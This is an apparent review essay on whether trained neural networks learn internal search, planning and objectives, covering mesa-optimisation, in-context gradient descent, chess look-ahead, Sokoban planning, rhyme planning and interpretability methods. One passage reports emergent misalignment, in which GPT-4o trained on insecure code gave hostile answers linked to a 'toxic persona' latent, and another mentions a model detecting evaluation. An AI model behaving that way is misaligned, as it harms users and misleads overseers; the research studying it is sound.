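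Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as a system that searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap isn't an optimiser, because it keeps water in a bottle without searching for ways to do so. Gradient descent is an optimiser, because it searches for weights that lower the loss. If gradient descent produces a network that is also an optimiser, they call that network a mesa-optimiser. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger acknowledged that optimisation is notoriously difficult to define and called this definition very mechanistic.

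The definition combines two claims, and either could be true without the other. A network could search without a single objective, for example by extending possible plans according to many separate rules. It could also represent a goal and reach it by learned habits, without comparing any plans.

### Why training might produce search

One of the paper's arguments concerns the variety of situations a network faces. Suppose there are N situations, each of which needs a completely different strategy. We can measure optimisation in bits, where each bit halves the set of strategies still under consideration. Training supplies P bits in total. It can spend f(x) of them on building a network that performs x bits of search whenever it runs, and must divide the rest among the N situations. Each situation then receives

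(P − f(x))/N + x

bits. As an illustration, let P be 1,000 and f(x) be 5x². With 10 situations, the best choice is x = 1, and search raises the total for each situation only from 100 bits to 100.5. With 100 situations, the best choice is x = 10, and the total rises from 10 bits to 15. Search therefore becomes more useful as situations become more varied.

Training that favours simple networks might also produce search, because a general method for solving mazes can take less space to describe than the full list of turns through one very long maze. If the preference for simplicity is strong enough, the network might learn the general method even when it only ever sees that one maze. Hubinger and colleagues also expected memory to make search more likely, since a recurrent network can store intermediate results and continue its search at the next step. They expected a penalty on running time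 to make search less likely, because it favours rules worked out in advance.

They hedged these claims, saying that the formula rests on "many questionable simplifying assumptions" and that the conditions for learned search were very poorly understood. They noted that gradient descent might never reach a search algorithm if a half-built one is useless. They thought many networks of the time were probably collections of finely tuned heuristics, and expected mesa-optimisers mainly in more advanced systems. Their most specific guess was that if a standard reinforcement learning agent with no built-in search could learn to play chess well, it would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search, given reasonable limits on computation.

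### Gradient descent inside a prompt

A language model that reads a few examples of a task can often do the next one without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. One explanation is that the model runs a learning algorithm in its activations. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) derived weights that would make a single layer of linear attention, which leaves out the softmax, perform one step of gradient descent.

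Suppose the prompt contains two examples, in which the input 1 has the output 2 and the input 2 has the output 4, and then asks for the output of 3. An ordinary learner could fit the model y = wx, starting from w = 0. With N examples and a learning rate η, one step of gradient descent on half the average squared error changes w by

(η/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − wxᵢ)xᵢ

With η = 0.2, this is 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1. The new model is y = x, so it predicts 3 for the input 3.

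An attention layer can reach the same answer without ever calculating w. It multiplies the new input by each example's input, which gives attention weights of 3 and 6. It then adds up the examples' outputs using these weights, which gives 3 × 2 + 6 × 4 = 30, and multiplies the result by 0.1 to get 3. The two calculations agree because they multiply the same numbers in a different order:

[(η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ] x = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(xᵢx)

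The same layer can subtract the new predictions from the examples' outputs, leaving errors of 1 and 2. A second layer can use these errors in place of the outputs. It adds 0.1 × (3 × 1 + 6 × 2) = 1.5 to the prediction, making it 4.5, exactly as a second step of gradient descent would. Further layers would bring it closer to 6. When the inputs are vectors, the products become dot products, which attention layers compute anyway.

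The team then trained a single linear attention layer on many such problems, each with ten examples and ten numbers per input. The layer's errors matched those of one gradient step, and both got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. The specific prediction about weights also held. After a correction for scale, the trained weights were so close to the predicted ones that averaging the two sets gave the same loss. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) helps explain this by proving that one linear attention layer can do no better than a single gradient step. According to the survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), results of this kind assume normally distributed inputs. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises a related proof by Ahn and colleagues, in which the best layer takes a step that can be longer in some directions than in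 others.

The plain theory was less accurate for deeper networks, which outperformed as many gradient steps as they had layers. Von Oswald and colleagues matched these networks closely with a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. For a network with five different layers, they had to tune ten numbers. The variant may describe the networks correctly, but in this case the researchers adjusted the theory to fit the networks.

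The derivation also assumes that each token contains both an input and its output. In ordinary sequences these are in separate tokens, so a network would first have to combine them. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) predicted that transformers trained only to predict the next item of an artificial sequence would learn to do this. After training, a linear probe could read the previous item almost perfectly from the output of the first attention layer. But researchers studying induction heads had already found this kind of copying, so the prediction was partly an extrapolation from their findings.

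### Does this happen in language models?

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that these studies mostly trained networks on the same kind of problem that later appeared in the prompt. Language models learn from ordinary text, and in-context learning appears as a by-product. Some weights can run gradient descent, but this doesn't imply that a language model has such weights.

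They also compared the derived weights with real ones. In a model the size of LLaMa-7B, two of the derived weight tables would be more than 99.99% zeros, while the real tables have far fewer. This objection is weaker than it looks, because von Oswald and colleagues had noted that only certain products of the tables need to match, and tables with few zeros can have the same product.

The order of the examples is a more serious problem. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples gives the same result in any order, but LLaMa-7B's output probabilities changed when Shen and colleagues gave it eight examples of news classification in ten different orders. This rules out an exact match with ordinary gradient descent, though not with every variant. In a language model, each token can attend only to earlier ones. *Beyond the Black Box* describes an analysis in which, under this restriction, the derived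 layer learns from examples one at a time. Such a learner is sensitive to order, but it may never converge to the best answer.

Later work has not resolved the matter. *Learning without training* (2025) calls implicit gradient descent a prominent hypothesis, and *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls the idea that each layer performs one gradient step "still-debated". *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) argues that models learn different strategies under different training conditions, which would mean that no single algorithm explains in-context learning.

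Even in the small networks, it is debatable whether this is search in the 2019 sense. A single linear attention layer computes a weighted sum without comparing candidates. A deeper network comes closer, since each layer reduces the error left by the one before, but it can do this without calculating the squared error. That objective appears in the researchers' derivation rather than in a separate part of the network. Training also used much the same objective, so these experiments don't test whether a network can acquire a different one.

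### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines tree search with a neural network. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. The network they studied is a 15-layer transformer that treats each square of the board as a token and chooses a move in a single pass. They asked whether it looks ahead to future moves or relies on heuristics about the current position.

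In the network's architecture, the final score for a move depends only on the activations at the squares where the piece starts and lands, so they guessed that the network would represent future moves similarly, at the squares involved. To test this, they chose 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that altered the stronger network's choice but barely affected the weaker one. They then copied activations from the changed board into the stronger network while it processed the original, one square and one layer at a time.

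The important square was where the player's next piece would land, after the opponent's reply. Replacing the activation there in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential unrelated square in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55. The hypothesis was only partly right, because the squares where pieces start and the opponent's move mattered less, and the team did not establish why.

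Jenner and colleagues then tested the attention heads one at a time, and one in layer 12 stood out. It often carried information from the landing square of the later move to that of the immediate move. Setting the attention weight between those two squares to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, while removing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. A simple probe could identify the player's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

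The team found the head by observation rather than predicting it. But they had said in advance which squares should hold information about future moves if the network looked ahead, and the interventions could have shown that those squares didn't matter. The network was also built to play chess rather than to test a theory.

Search compares alternatives, so looking ahead along one line of play isn't yet search, as Jenner and colleagues acknowledge. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports evidence that the same network considers several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though how it does so varies greatly from position to position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles where the network seems to find the solution and then abandon it, and argues that learned preferences can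 override look-ahead. A network can therefore contain something like search without always acting on the result.

These findings fit the 2019 guess about chess, but Hubinger and colleagues imagined an agent that learned to play by itself. This network instead learned to copy the results of an earlier Leela system that did use tree search, which may have made look-ahead more likely.

### Plans in Sokoban

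Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets and can easily get a box stuck. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied a recurrent network that learned the game through reinforcement learning, with no built-in planner or explicit model of how the game works. Earlier experiments had shown that the network does better when given extra time to compute before moving. This suggested that the network was planning, but heuristics might also have produced the improvement.

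The team reasoned that a plan inside this network would probably consist of information about individual squares, because what happens to a square in Sokoban depends only on its neighbours and the network's layers keep the same grid layout as the board. They chose two candidates for this information: the direction from which the player will next step onto a square, and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it.

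Linear probes recovered both from the network's activations far better than from the picture of the board. Letting the probes use a square's neighbours as well barely improved them, so the information was indeed stored square by square. The recovered arrows formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive steps of computation, the network extended routes forwards from boxes and backwards from targets at the same time. In one example it started on an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. Changing the plan in the activations could also change what the agent did.

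This is a good example of prediction from theory, because Bush and colleagues specified the contents of the plan and had a reason for expecting them at each square. They did not predict the algorithm, but identified it by watching plans form. It differs from the planning methods engineers usually build into such agents. The result fits the 2019 expectation that recurrent networks would be more likely to learn search, though one agent is too little evidence of a general tendency.

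### Rhymes before the line begins

The best-known example of planning in a language model comes from a 2025 study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had set out to show that the model chose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line. They found instead that features for possible rhyming words were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed one of these features and added one for a different word, the model wrote a line that led to the new word. The same change at other positions had no effect.

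The evidence from intervention is strong, but the discovery began with observation rather than a theoretical prediction. The evidence also doesn't show that the model compares whole lines and picks the best. The model might instead choose a suitable word and then write towards it.

Results from other models are more mixed. *What's the plan?* (2026) steers rhymes and answers to questions in many models with a simpler method, and finds circuits similar to those in Haiku. But in most open models of up to about 30 billion parameters, the planning seems to happen at the last word of the first line, not at the line break. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, tested models of more than ten sizes from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three families, a linear probe could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break, more easily in larger models. But when they replaced the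 activations there, only Gemma-3-27B depended on them. A probe alone would have made planning at the line break look much more common.

### One goal or several?

None of these studies isolated an objective. Hubinger and colleagues had given the example of an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. They imagined that it would learn a single objective, which might be to seek doors or to seek anything red. The difference would show only when it met a blue door.

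In 2022, Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed an alternative called shard theory. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in situations like those where it previously led to reward. For example, a baby who has enjoyed juice may develop a tendency to reach for juice when a bottle is in view, and separate tendencies to play with toys or approach adults. Shard theory therefore predicts that a trained agent will have several goals, each active in different contexts.

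In an online comment that seems to predate the experiment described below, Turner applied shard theory to an agent that always starts on the left of a maze and has to reach a red exit somewhere on the right. He expected it to acquire one tendency to go right and another to approach red things, and to follow either competently. He added that the theory was not yet at the stage of "precise predictions". It had no exact definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network. One could make it more precise by saying that a network contains fairly separate circuits, each favouring a kind of behaviour that earned reward in the past.

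In 2023 Turner, Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer studied a convolutional network that other researchers had trained to guide a mouse through a maze to cheese. The mouse always started at the bottom left, and during training the cheese was always within a five-by-five area at the top right. Before releasing their results, they published a questionnaire asking readers how likely various findings were. Turner promised to share the results whether or not they were impressive. The table lists the main questions about the network's internals.

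| Question | Forecast requested |
|---|---|
| By how much can edits to activations reduce the mouse's success at reaching cheese, without making it much worse at reaching the corner? | Probability of a 50%, 70%, 90% or 99% reduction |
| Can a linear probe about halfway through the network locate the cheese with more than 70% accuracy? | Probability |
| Will the team conclude that the network combines a policy of pursuing cheese with one of pursuing the corner? | Probability |
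| What share of activations must someone edit by hand to send the mouse to a range of places in most mazes? | Probability that 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% or 10% is enough, or that it is impossible |
| Does the network plan with one objective, have several goals active in different contexts, or have something stranger? | Three probabilities adding up to 1 |
| How often does the network prefer the move that leads to the position it values most? | Probability of at least 25%, 50%, 75%, 95% or 99.5% |

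The 2019 picture and shard theory differ on whether a trained network has one objective or several, and few other forecasts about a network's internals are as explicit.

When the cheese was outside its usual area, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner, depending on the layout of the maze. The team found eleven channels halfway through the network that tracked the position of the cheese. Each channel is a grid of activations that roughly follows the layout of the picture. Increasing the activation at another place in one of these channels could draw the mouse there, although not reliably. The team also measured how the presence of cheese changed the network's activations. When they subtracted that change, the mouse tended to ignore the cheese and head for the corner.

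This favours several goals over a single fixed one, and the interventions show that the network uses its representation of the cheese. But other researchers had already seen similar agents head for the place where the reward used to be, so the tendency to go to the corner was not a new prediction. A network with a single objective that gives weight to both the cheese and the corner might also behave in much the same way. To exclude this, researchers would need to show that the network has a separate circuit for each goal and that the situation determines which circuit controls its behaviour.

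The questionnaire was also a weaker test than it might appear. The team published it after finishing the first phase of experiments, so it tested readers' forecasts rather than the team's own, which they had recorded privately as they went along. Two of the questions asked what the team "will conclude", so the answers depended on the judgement of people who favoured one theory. There seems to be no published tally of how well readers did, or of how supporters of shard theory compared with everyone else.

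Turner said the team had looked for shards and that he thought they had found them. He also said he would not have tried the project or its interventions without shard theory. But he had not yet worked out how much the theory had contributed, and expected the answer to depend on a careful look at the predictions he had recorded. The published evidence shows more clearly that shard theory suggested a fruitful experiment than that it predicted the result.

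### What would count against the 2019 picture?

There is now good evidence of learned planning in the chess network and the Sokoban agent, and some in a few language models. Nobody could take that for granted in 2019, so Hubinger and colleagues deserve credit for their guess about chess in particular. The evidence for an internal objective is much weaker. The maze network represents where the cheese is, but the experiments did not show that it compares plans for getting there. The chess network has a separate output that estimates the chances of winning, but engineers trained it to produce that output, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether look-ahead uses it. Nobody has yet identified candidate plans, a component that scores them, and a choice that depends on the scores, all in one network that learned to plan.

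Finding networks without a mesa-optimiser, however many, cannot refute the general claim that training may produce one. The arguments supporting that claim are easier to refute. To test whether variety favours search, researchers could train otherwise identical networks on ten, a thousand and a million different mazes and measure how much each depends on representations of future moves. If that dependence did not increase with the number of mazes, even in networks large enough to search, the result would count against the argument. The guess about chess would be wrong if a network learned to play strongly without any search to copy, and removing every trace of future moves from its activations left it just as strong.

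Testing for an objective requires a different intervention. In a Sokoban agent, researchers could look for a component that scores possible routes and change the score of one route. If the agent has an objective in the 2019 sense, this should change which route it chooses but not its predictions of where each route leads. If different components determined the choice in different situations, that would favour shard theory. If the agent planned well but had no such component, because separate rules guided each extension of a route, it would have learned to search without an explicit objective.

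## How does prediction from theory compare with discovery by inspection?

Researchers discovered rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku through an experiment meant to show that the model did not plan ahead. They have found many other well-known mechanisms by examining a trained network and following up on surprises. In some cases a theorist could have predicted part of the mechanism beforehand, and in others theory became useful only after the discovery.

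### Induction heads

A transformer that reads "The cat sat on the mat. The cat" can predict "sat" by finding the earlier "cat" and copying the token that came next. This needs two attention heads in different layers. The first head stores at each position a record of the token before it, so the position of "sat" also holds "cat". The second head, called the induction head, searches these records for the current token, "cat", finds it in the record at "sat", and copies "sat" as the prediction.

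Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, found induction heads in small transformers without MLPs. They measured how much each second-layer head used the output of each first-layer head. Most used very little, but a few relied on one first-layer head that attended mainly to the previous token. On the opening of a Harry Potter novel, these few often attended to earlier copies of the next token. They still did so on repeated sequences of random tokens, where knowledge of language doesn't help with prediction. One-layer models had no such heads.

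*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training and disabled attention heads more than 50,000 times. Induction heads formed in a short period early in training, when the models also became much better at in-context learning, the use of earlier text to predict later text. When the team changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement moved too. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the ability. The team suggested that similar heads account for most in-context learning in large models, but described their evidence there as mainly correlational.

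Later tests support a narrower claim. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance on an artificial task. A model with 3 billion parameters became much less accurate but still beat chance. Yin and Steinhardt found in 2025 that a model's ability to learn a task from a few examples depends mostly on other heads.

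No one seems to have predicted induction heads from theory before 2021, although the premises were available. If each text comes from a source with its own fixed probabilities for which token follows which, a good predictor must look up what followed earlier copies of the current token. Edelman and colleagues showed in 2024 that induction heads can carry out the best possible strategy for such a source.

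Theory has since added conditions for induction heads. Sanford and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer would have to be large to do the induction-head task. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that training a simplified transformer stays within 19 dimensions of the space of possible weights. In their experiments, only three of those dimensions mattered for forming the induction head, and the time it took to form grew with the square of the context length.

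Experiments on ordinary text give a different rule. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted the number of training updates before the heads appear to

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 · C^0.62)

where B is the number of sequences per update and C is their length in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates, and with 512 sequences about 780. Model size made no significant difference. Longer contexts therefore bring the heads forward, whereas in the simplified transformer they delay them. Aoyama and colleagues attribute the earlier start to the larger number of tokens that the network sees at each update. When they varied only the share of passages containing a repeated pair of tokens, more repetition made the heads develop faster once they had started to form, but did not significantly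 change when they started. The fitted rule is accurate, with a correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed amounts of training text, but it comes from experiments rather than a derivation. The same experiments showed when the heads fail to form, which included contexts of 16 tokens or fewer and data in which only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair.

### Two discoveries in image classifiers

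In 2021 Ludwig Schubert and colleagues described high-low frequency detectors, neurons in an image classifier that respond to fine detail on one side of a small region and smooth or coarse patterns on the other. Fine-pattern detectors excite each neuron from the first side and inhibit it from the other, and coarse-pattern detectors do the reverse. The network uses these neurons to find the edges of objects, which often stand out sharply against a blurred background.

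Efficient coding had predicted edge detectors, but not artificial neurons that detect boundaries between finer and coarser detail. Vision scientists had long modelled the detection of texture boundaries with a similar design, though, in which one set of filters compares the outputs of another. In 2023 Zhiwei Ding and colleagues found a related pattern in the visual cortex of mice. They trained a network to predict the responses of individual cells, used it to design images that should excite those cells, and showed the images to mice. Some cells responded to a texture in one part of their field of view and a fixed pattern in the other, and the border between the parts tended to match boundaries between finer and coarser detail. These cells match the artificial neurons only loosely, but a feature first described in an artificial network helps make sense of a finding in the brain.

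Neural collapse, the gathering of a classifier's final activations around one evenly spaced point per class, has a much more complete theory. Vardan Papyan, X. Y. Han and David Donoho reported it in 2020 across seven sets of images and three types of network. Measured from their common centre, the points are equally long vectors at equal angles, and the weights that score each class line up with them. For K classes, the vectors add up to zero, so the cosine c between any two must satisfy

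K + K(K − 1)c = 0, and therefore c = −1/(K − 1)

With ten classes, c is −0.11. Theorists explained the arrangement by treating the final activations as numbers that training can set freely and finding the values that minimise the loss.

That calculation also shows that the arrangement needs K − 1 dimensions, so it can't appear in a language model that chooses among 50,000 tokens with a few thousand dimensions. In 2021 Cong Fang and colleagues used a similar model to study classes of unequal size. They predicted that, beyond a certain imbalance, the weights for the rare classes would all point the same way, so the network couldn't tell those classes apart. They then observed this in trained networks. An explanation that began as accommodation had led to a theory-first prediction. But it covers only the end of the network's calculation and doesn't explain how earlier layers recognise a cat.

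### Counting the characters in a line

Many documents have lines of limited width. To predict a line break in one, a language model has to compute the length of the current line, the maximum line length and whether the next word fits, though its input is only tokens. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) worked out much of how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. In one example, the limit is 50 characters, the line already has 42, and the next word should be "aluminum". The word needs nine characters, including the space before it, so the model starts a new line.

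The model represents the character count as a position on a curve that winds through about six dimensions, and the width of the previous line as a position on another curve. An attention head rotates the two curves so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The head therefore attends strongly to the last line break when the end of the line is near. One such head could not distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, but several heads with different offsets can. Replacing the activation for 42 characters with the average for another count changed the model's prediction about the line break.

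A theory of optimal prediction would have implied that the model must track this information, but not the form. Part of the form did have a forecast. Chris Olah, one of the team, had predicted that curves of this kind would ripple when a network packs them into few dimensions, and Gorton later saw such ripples in a vision model. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that points on a circle should resemble their neighbours and nothing else. With five dimensions, a network can keep only a constant and two pairs of waves, so with equal weights the similarity of two points separated by an angle θ is

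(1 + 2cos θ + 2cos 2θ) / 5

This falls from 1 to 0 at 72 degrees and to −0.25 at 108 degrees, then rises to 0.2 at 180 degrees. Gurnee and colleagues found the same fall and rise in Haiku's character counts, then argued that it is the best compromise between using few dimensions and keeping different counts distinct. After finding one boundary head, they had also correctly predicted that there were others, reasoning that one head could not produce enough curvature.

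### Personas and emergent misalignment

In early 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for its cause by comparing sparse autoencoder latents before and after this kind of training. Several latents that had become more active seemed to represent kinds of character, and one "toxic persona" latent had the largest effect. Strengthening it in a normal model produced similar misbehaviour, and weakening it in an affected model reduced the problem.

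Jacob Andreas proposed in 2022 that language models infer the beliefs and goals of a text's author and use them to predict the rest. If so, code with hidden flaws is evidence about its author's character. The proposal therefore hinted that training a model on such code could change its behaviour elsewhere, but it did not specify which narrow training sets would have this effect, or how large it would be. A theory that predicted both could be tested on training data nobody had tried, and would be more useful to developers than another explanation of the known cases.

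### When inspection misleads

Researchers can still misdescribe a mechanism they found by inspection. In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues collected the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT. The sentences from one collection of texts often seemed to share a clear theme, but those from another collection pointed to a different theme for the same neuron. In 2023 Peter Hase and colleagues reported that a popular method for locating a fact inside a language model gave almost no guidance about which layer to edit in order to change that fact. In each case a plausible explanation failed when researchers used it to predict something new.

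*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) studies its title question in 270 small transformers trained to classify strings of brackets. Each training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and was correctly nested, or had neither property. A network could therefore succeed by counting brackets or by checking the nesting. Only strings such as ")(", which have equal numbers but the wrong order, reveal which rule a network uses, and the team kept these out of training.

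They then looked for attention heads that, on ordinary strings, distinguished positions where closing brackets had so far outnumbered opening ones. Among the 180 networks with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head mostly followed the nesting rule on the new strings. But only 68% of the networks that followed the rule had such a head. Wen and colleagues had already proved that a transformer can check brackets with uniform attention, which explains how this search could miss the others.

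The team next tested on networks that had not been used to fit the predictor. Each score below is the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen nesting network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so guessing would score 0.5. For the last column, the team held out all networks with one combination of depth and weight decay.

| Predictor | New networks, familiar settings | New networks, new settings |
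|---|---|---|
| Presence of the head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five simple attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay only | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Looking inside a network was therefore unnecessary when similar networks had already shown what its training settings lead to, but useful otherwise. In a second experiment, with 79 language models that turned statements into questions, the score for a comparable head was 0.76. These are simple tasks with known rules, and Li and colleagues don't claim that the method would work as well in large models.

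Interventions showed that one kind of head supported the nesting rule, as expected. Another kind was an equally good sign that a network followed the rule, but flattening its attention unexpectedly made the network follow the rule more closely. A pattern can therefore predict behaviour without causing it. Such a pattern would fail the intervention test as a mechanism for nesting, but would still be worth monitoring.

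### Comparing the two records

Discovery by inspection has worked in larger networks than detailed prediction from theory has. The studies of line length and personas examined commercial models, and the rule of Aoyama and colleagues covers induction heads in models with up to 7 billion parameters. Theory's most exact successes have been in networks of a few layers. In larger models, as with dictionaries of features and the J-space, theory suggested what kind of structure to look for, but researchers still had to find the particular directions.

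Theory is more precise than inspection where its assumptions hold. It predicted the network width needed to add several numbers and the dataset size at which a learner should switch from a pentagon to a hexagon. Inspection can give precise details of a particular network, such as which attention heads count characters in the language model Haiku, but those details may differ in the next model. Theory explained why a network should use waves for modular addition, but researchers had to inspect the network to find which five frequencies it had learned.

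Neither approach has a known error rate. Published failures of theory include the prediction that no coordinate of the residual stream would be special, and the idea that path integration alone produces grid cells. Failed inspections are reported less often, because researchers who find nothing seldom have a paper to write. Gurnee and colleagues report that they first tried probing and patching without sparse features, and failed because they were looking for the wrong quantities. We know this only because the project later succeeded. The figures of 96% and 68% for the bracket heads are unusual because they cover both kinds of error.

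Theory is much better than inspection at ruling things out. A search may find no induction head because it used the wrong test, but a proof can show that no small enough one-layer transformer has one. Experiments can also establish absence fairly well when researchers vary the training conditions, as the work on short contexts did, but this requires many networks.

The computing and researchers' time that each approach needs are harder to compare. Training all the bracket networks took about 25 hours on one high-end graphics processor. The line-length study used a dictionary of 10 million features, and the team say its geometric analysis took a lot of researchers' time. A derivation needs little computing and applies to any network that meets its assumptions, although checking whether a real network meets them can require the same laborious inspection.

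Comparing the two approaches by counting successes would be misleading, partly because they take different risks. Someone who inspects a network can report whatever they find, but a theorist has to get a specific prediction right. Theorists also choose problems they can solve, and far fewer people work from theory. It is also unclear what counts as one success. The prediction for networks that combine shuffles was right about the matrices but wrong about how neurons multiply them.

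The approaches also depend on each other. Gurnee and colleagues doubt that they could have understood the line-length mechanism without sparse features, and the method for finding those features is based on the superposition hypothesis. Theory therefore contributed to the discovery of Haiku's character counts, along with inspection. The superposition hypothesis itself began as an explanation for neurons that researchers had found by inspection.

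### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

Since late 2025, researchers have argued openly about how much understanding to aim for. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a move away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It now works on problems it thinks matter directly for developing artificial general intelligence safely, and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are objectively scored stand-ins for the real goal. The team recommends trying simple methods such as prompting and probing first, and limiting the time spent on curiosity-driven research. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) gave an example in which simple steering worked better than complex methods on a Claude model that could tell when it was being evaluated.

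On this approach, a theory is valuable if it leads to something that works better than simple alternatives. The prediction that features form pentagons would not qualify, but the account of how Adam produces outliers would, because it led to an optimiser that makes models easier to compress.

Leo Gao replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* that people had exaggerated the failure of the ambitious programme. He wants to understand fully how networks work, and points to progress in finding circuits that are simpler and more faithful to the network. These circuits still come from examining trained networks, so his reply is not a defence of theory-first prediction. Others expect more from theory. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* suggests that ambitious work might contribute to a theory of intelligence, or guarantee that an AI system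 honestly reports its beliefs, and asks what comparable benefit pragmatic work offers. Such guarantees are a long way off. The closest results so far are probably the proofs for networks that combine shuffles, which guaranteed high accuracy for fewer than half of 100 small networks.

Other replies question how interpretability research should be judged. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that if interpretability must always beat methods that ignore a model's internals, only work that wins that comparison will survive, whether or not it produces understanding. Orgad, Barez and colleagues, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, would judge findings by the decisions they make possible outside the field. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that both camps are missing something, but credits the pragmatic one with testing its ideas against real behaviour. Either camp, and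 theorists too, could test their ideas by forecasting what a model will do on unfamiliar inputs, as in the bracket experiment.

A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody can foresee how the most important breakthroughs will be used, and cites Newton and Darwin. Sparse coding is a smaller example. Olshausen and Field developed their method in 1996 to explain cells in the visual cortex, and no proxy task of the time would have measured its value for finding a persona inside GPT-4o, as it was later used to do.

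## Could a general theory predict the internals of frontier models?

Sparse coding helped researchers find a persona inside GPT-4o, but no theory had predicted it. To predict such a feature in the next large model, a theorist would have to start from the architecture, data, loss function and optimiser that engineers choose before training. If two networks built from the same ingredients can develop different mechanisms because their random starting weights differ, a general theory can at best give the odds that a particular network contains a given mechanism.

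Small networks do sometimes differ like this, as when some learn the clock algorithm for modular addition and others learn the pizza algorithm. But networks with different algorithms may still represent their inputs similarly, and some researchers argue that these representations should become more alike as networks improve.

### Why networks might converge

John Wentworth, who repaired the good regulator theorem, also proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis. In a sealed container of gas, almost all the detail about the molecules is lost in noise before it can affect anything far away, but a few summary quantities, such as temperature and pressure, still matter. Wentworth's hypothesis is that most of the world is like this, and that people and many kinds of AI will settle on roughly the same summaries as their concepts. If so, a theorist could work out some of a network's concepts by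 studying the world instead of the network. This is feasible for a gas, but much harder for concepts such as trees or promises.

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes a related claim that is easier to measure. It argues that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. A photograph and its caption both partly record the same event, so a network that learns enough from either kind of record might come to represent the event itself. The researchers expect larger models to converge more, because few representations work well for many tasks at once and large networks are more likely to find them. They also think that networks' bias toward simple solutions rules out needlessly complicated alternatives.

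They derive the shared representation for an idealised world. Suppose a network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs drawn at random. If it does this as well as possible, the vectors f(a) and f(b) for two observations satisfy

f(a)·f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If lightning and thunder occur together eight times as often as they would by chance, the logarithm is about 2.1. Now suppose that every event has exactly one picture and exactly one description. The probabilities are then the same for pictures as for descriptions, so both networks learn the same products, and their vectors can differ only by a rotation or reflection. The explanation for the circle of months uses similar reasoning about words.

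Real pictures and descriptions don't correspond so neatly. Huh and colleagues point out that the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to convey in an image. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that separately trained models learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if both kinds of data depict the same world and the training pairs relate the same states of it. The paper suggests that ordinary language models match vision models only partly because their training doesn't meet both conditions. Its own 109-million-parameter encoder did better than language models 660 times larger.

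### How alike are they?

Huh and colleagues compared models by checking which items had similar vectors in each model. Each item was a picture from Wikipedia with its caption. They gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models. For each item, they listed the ten others with the closest vectors in each model. If two models' lists share four items, that item scores 0.4. The score for the two models is the average over all items.

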